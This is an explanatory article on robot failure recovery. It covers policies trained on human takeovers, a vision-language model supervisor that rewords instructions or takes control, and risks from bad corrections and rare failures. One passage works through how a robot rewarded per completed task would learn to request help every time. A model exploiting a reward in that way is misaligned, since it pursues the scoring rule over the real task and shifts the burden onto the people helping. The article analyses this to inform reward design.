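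The policy trained on takeovers became much worse at ordinary tasks. It succeeded from only 14% of fresh starts and never succeeded in five of the ten task groups. This was partly because it had copied the operator's slow movements. Of its 61 successes, 59 missed a stricter time limit based on the length of the original demonstrations. Mixing in demonstrations helped under the 60-second limit but barely did under the stricter one.

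One alternative is to keep the original policy for ordinary work and switch to the takeover-trained one only after a failure. *FailPoint-X* didn't test this combination, which would need to detect failures reliably and later switch back to the original policy. The study also used one operator, one starting policy and one training run per method. It didn't test whether the operator's 19 hours would have been better spent recording new demonstrations.

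### When an AI supervisor takes over

Shen and colleagues built RoboHarness-Zero, which leaves the robot's policy unchanged and has a vision-language model supervise it. In the main test, the supervisor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By default, the supervisor checks camera images and the robot's state after every eight seconds of movement. It does nothing if the robot is making progress, but if the robot stalls or goes for the wrong object, it first rewords the instruction. The supervisor can usually take control only after two physical failures on the same step, such as two missed grasps, but it can do so sooner if the robot drops an object or moves unsafely.

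In one episode, the robot had to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on a cutting board. It stalled at a drawer, so the supervisor, without taking over, told it to "Place the green-handled peeler on the cutting board". The robot brought a knife. The supervisor then took over, moved the gripper to the peeler and returned control to the policy, which finished the job.

Across 200 simulated kitchen scenes, the policy succeeded in 115 on its own and in 141 with the supervisor. The supervisor rescued 37 of the 85 failures and lost 11 of the 115 successes. Repeating the original instruction at regular intervals, with no supervisor, gave 113 successes, so the overall gain didn't come from interrupting the robot. Some of the individual rescues may still have been luck, because in ten of the 37 the supervisor only watched, and repeating the instruction also succeeded in nine of those ten.

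Recovery after the supervisor intervened was the weak point. In a separate audit with GPT-6.1 Sol as the supervisor, the robot recovered from only 11 of 35 failed attempts at a skill. It left 22 unfinished, and the outcome of the other two was unclear. The supervisor took control in 25 of the 35 cases, and the robot recovered in nine of them.

The paper explains the failed handoffs and retries using the main test, with GPT-6 Astra. There, 35 interventions were the first in their episode and immediately followed a recorded error (the match with the audit's 35 is a coincidence). The robot later completed the affected step in 20 cases and failed in 13, with two unclear:

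- In six failures, safety rules blocked the retry or the handoff.
- In five, the policy got control back but couldn't find or select the target.
- In two, the robot never recovered an object it had dropped.

The five lost targets show why handing back control is difficult. The supervisor chooses the position from which the policy has to resume, and the policy may handle that position badly. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) addresses the same problem in training data by checking that the robot's policy can continue from the point where a recovery example ends. A supervisor could make a similar check by letting the policy move for a few seconds before considering the handoff complete.

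Retries can also fail because of bugs that are simple to fix. In three of the 11 lost successes, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed, which made a second attempt impossible. A log that recorded only "takeover failed" wouldn't show this cause.

Supervision is also slow. The supervisor handled an average of 71 requests per episode, and waiting for its answers took up 87% of the running time. This delay is presumably harmless in a simulated kitchen, but a pan on a real stove would keep heating during it.

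### Can a robot learn to depend on help?

The human-robot teams in the Sirius experiments completed every task, so their success rate couldn't show whether the robot was improving. Liu and colleagues therefore tested each new policy without human help and found that performance improved from round to round. The share of steps under human control also fell, but each task had only one operator, who might have intervened less because they had come to trust the robot more.

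A company can run a similar test by withholding help on a random sample of tasks where a delay or failure would do no harm. If the robot's unaided success rate stays flat while its assisted rate rises, the improvement comes from the helpers.

The risk is greater if the robot decides when to ask for help. Suppose its training gives it one point for each completed task, with or without help, and help raises its chance of success from 70% to 95%. It will learn to ask every time. Subtracting 0.2 points per request doesn't change this, because asking still earns an average of 0.75 points and working alone earns only 0.70. With that penalty, the robot would work alone only if its own chance of success exceeded 75%. But if the penalty is too large, the robot will carry on when it should stop, so engineers shouldn't penalize requests about safety.

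### What if the person's correction is bad?

Sirius gives a person's corrections the most weight, however good or bad they are. This was fairly safe in a laboratory where every task ended successfully. On a street, a car trained this way could learn to copy the remote operator in Austin who steered into a metal fence, because the log would label that steering as an intervention and each step of it would count several times as much as a step of ordinary driving.

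Checking the outcome would exclude the fence crash, but it doesn't catch every poor correction. *FailPoint-X* accepted only successful recoveries, and its policy still learned to move too slowly. Engineers could also compare each correction's speed with the speed of normal work, and have a second person review a sample of the corrections.

Software that estimates the value of each action also needs checking. In *FailPoint-X*, the researchers expected the value-weighted method to give recoveries more weight than failures. Instead, it gave stretches of failure an average weight of 5.63 and recoveries 1.54. The effect was limited because recoveries were so much more common that they still supplied 95% of the training samples.

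### Rare failures that stay in the system

Fixing the most common failure first can greatly reduce the number of takeovers while leaving most of the danger. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots gets stuck behind rubbish bags 200 times a month, at a cost of $5 each time. Once every ten months, a robot rolls off a kerb into traffic, at an average cost of $50,000. The first problem costs $1,000 a month and the second averages $5,000. Fixing the first removes nearly every event from the log but only a sixth of the expected cost.

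Lindsey's record has a similar imbalance. Bumper collisions made up 62% of the robot's requests for help, and visitors resolved 91% of them on the spot. Entries into closed areas made up less than 1%, but none of those requests led to a recovery. Staff sometimes closed an area because a school group was there, so entering it could matter more than a collision.

Training can make the imbalance worse. When Liu and colleagues limited Sirius to 500 stored episodes, the best rule was to delete the episodes with the fewest interventions first. This matched or beat keeping every episode, and training reached a good policy twice as fast. But if one episode had a single takeover that stopped the arm from hitting someone, and another had six takeovers for clumsy grasps, the rule would delete the first one sooner. A company that uses this rule should exempt episodes with severe events from deletion.

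Engineers also can't easily tell whether a fix for a rare failure has worked. If robots used to roll off a kerb once every ten months, then by the rule of three, even 30 months without a repeat would show only that the rate is probably no higher than before. Because waiting is a poor test, engineers would have to replay the logged incident many times with different speeds, kerb heights and weather, and hold back the new software if the robot still rolls into the road in any replay.
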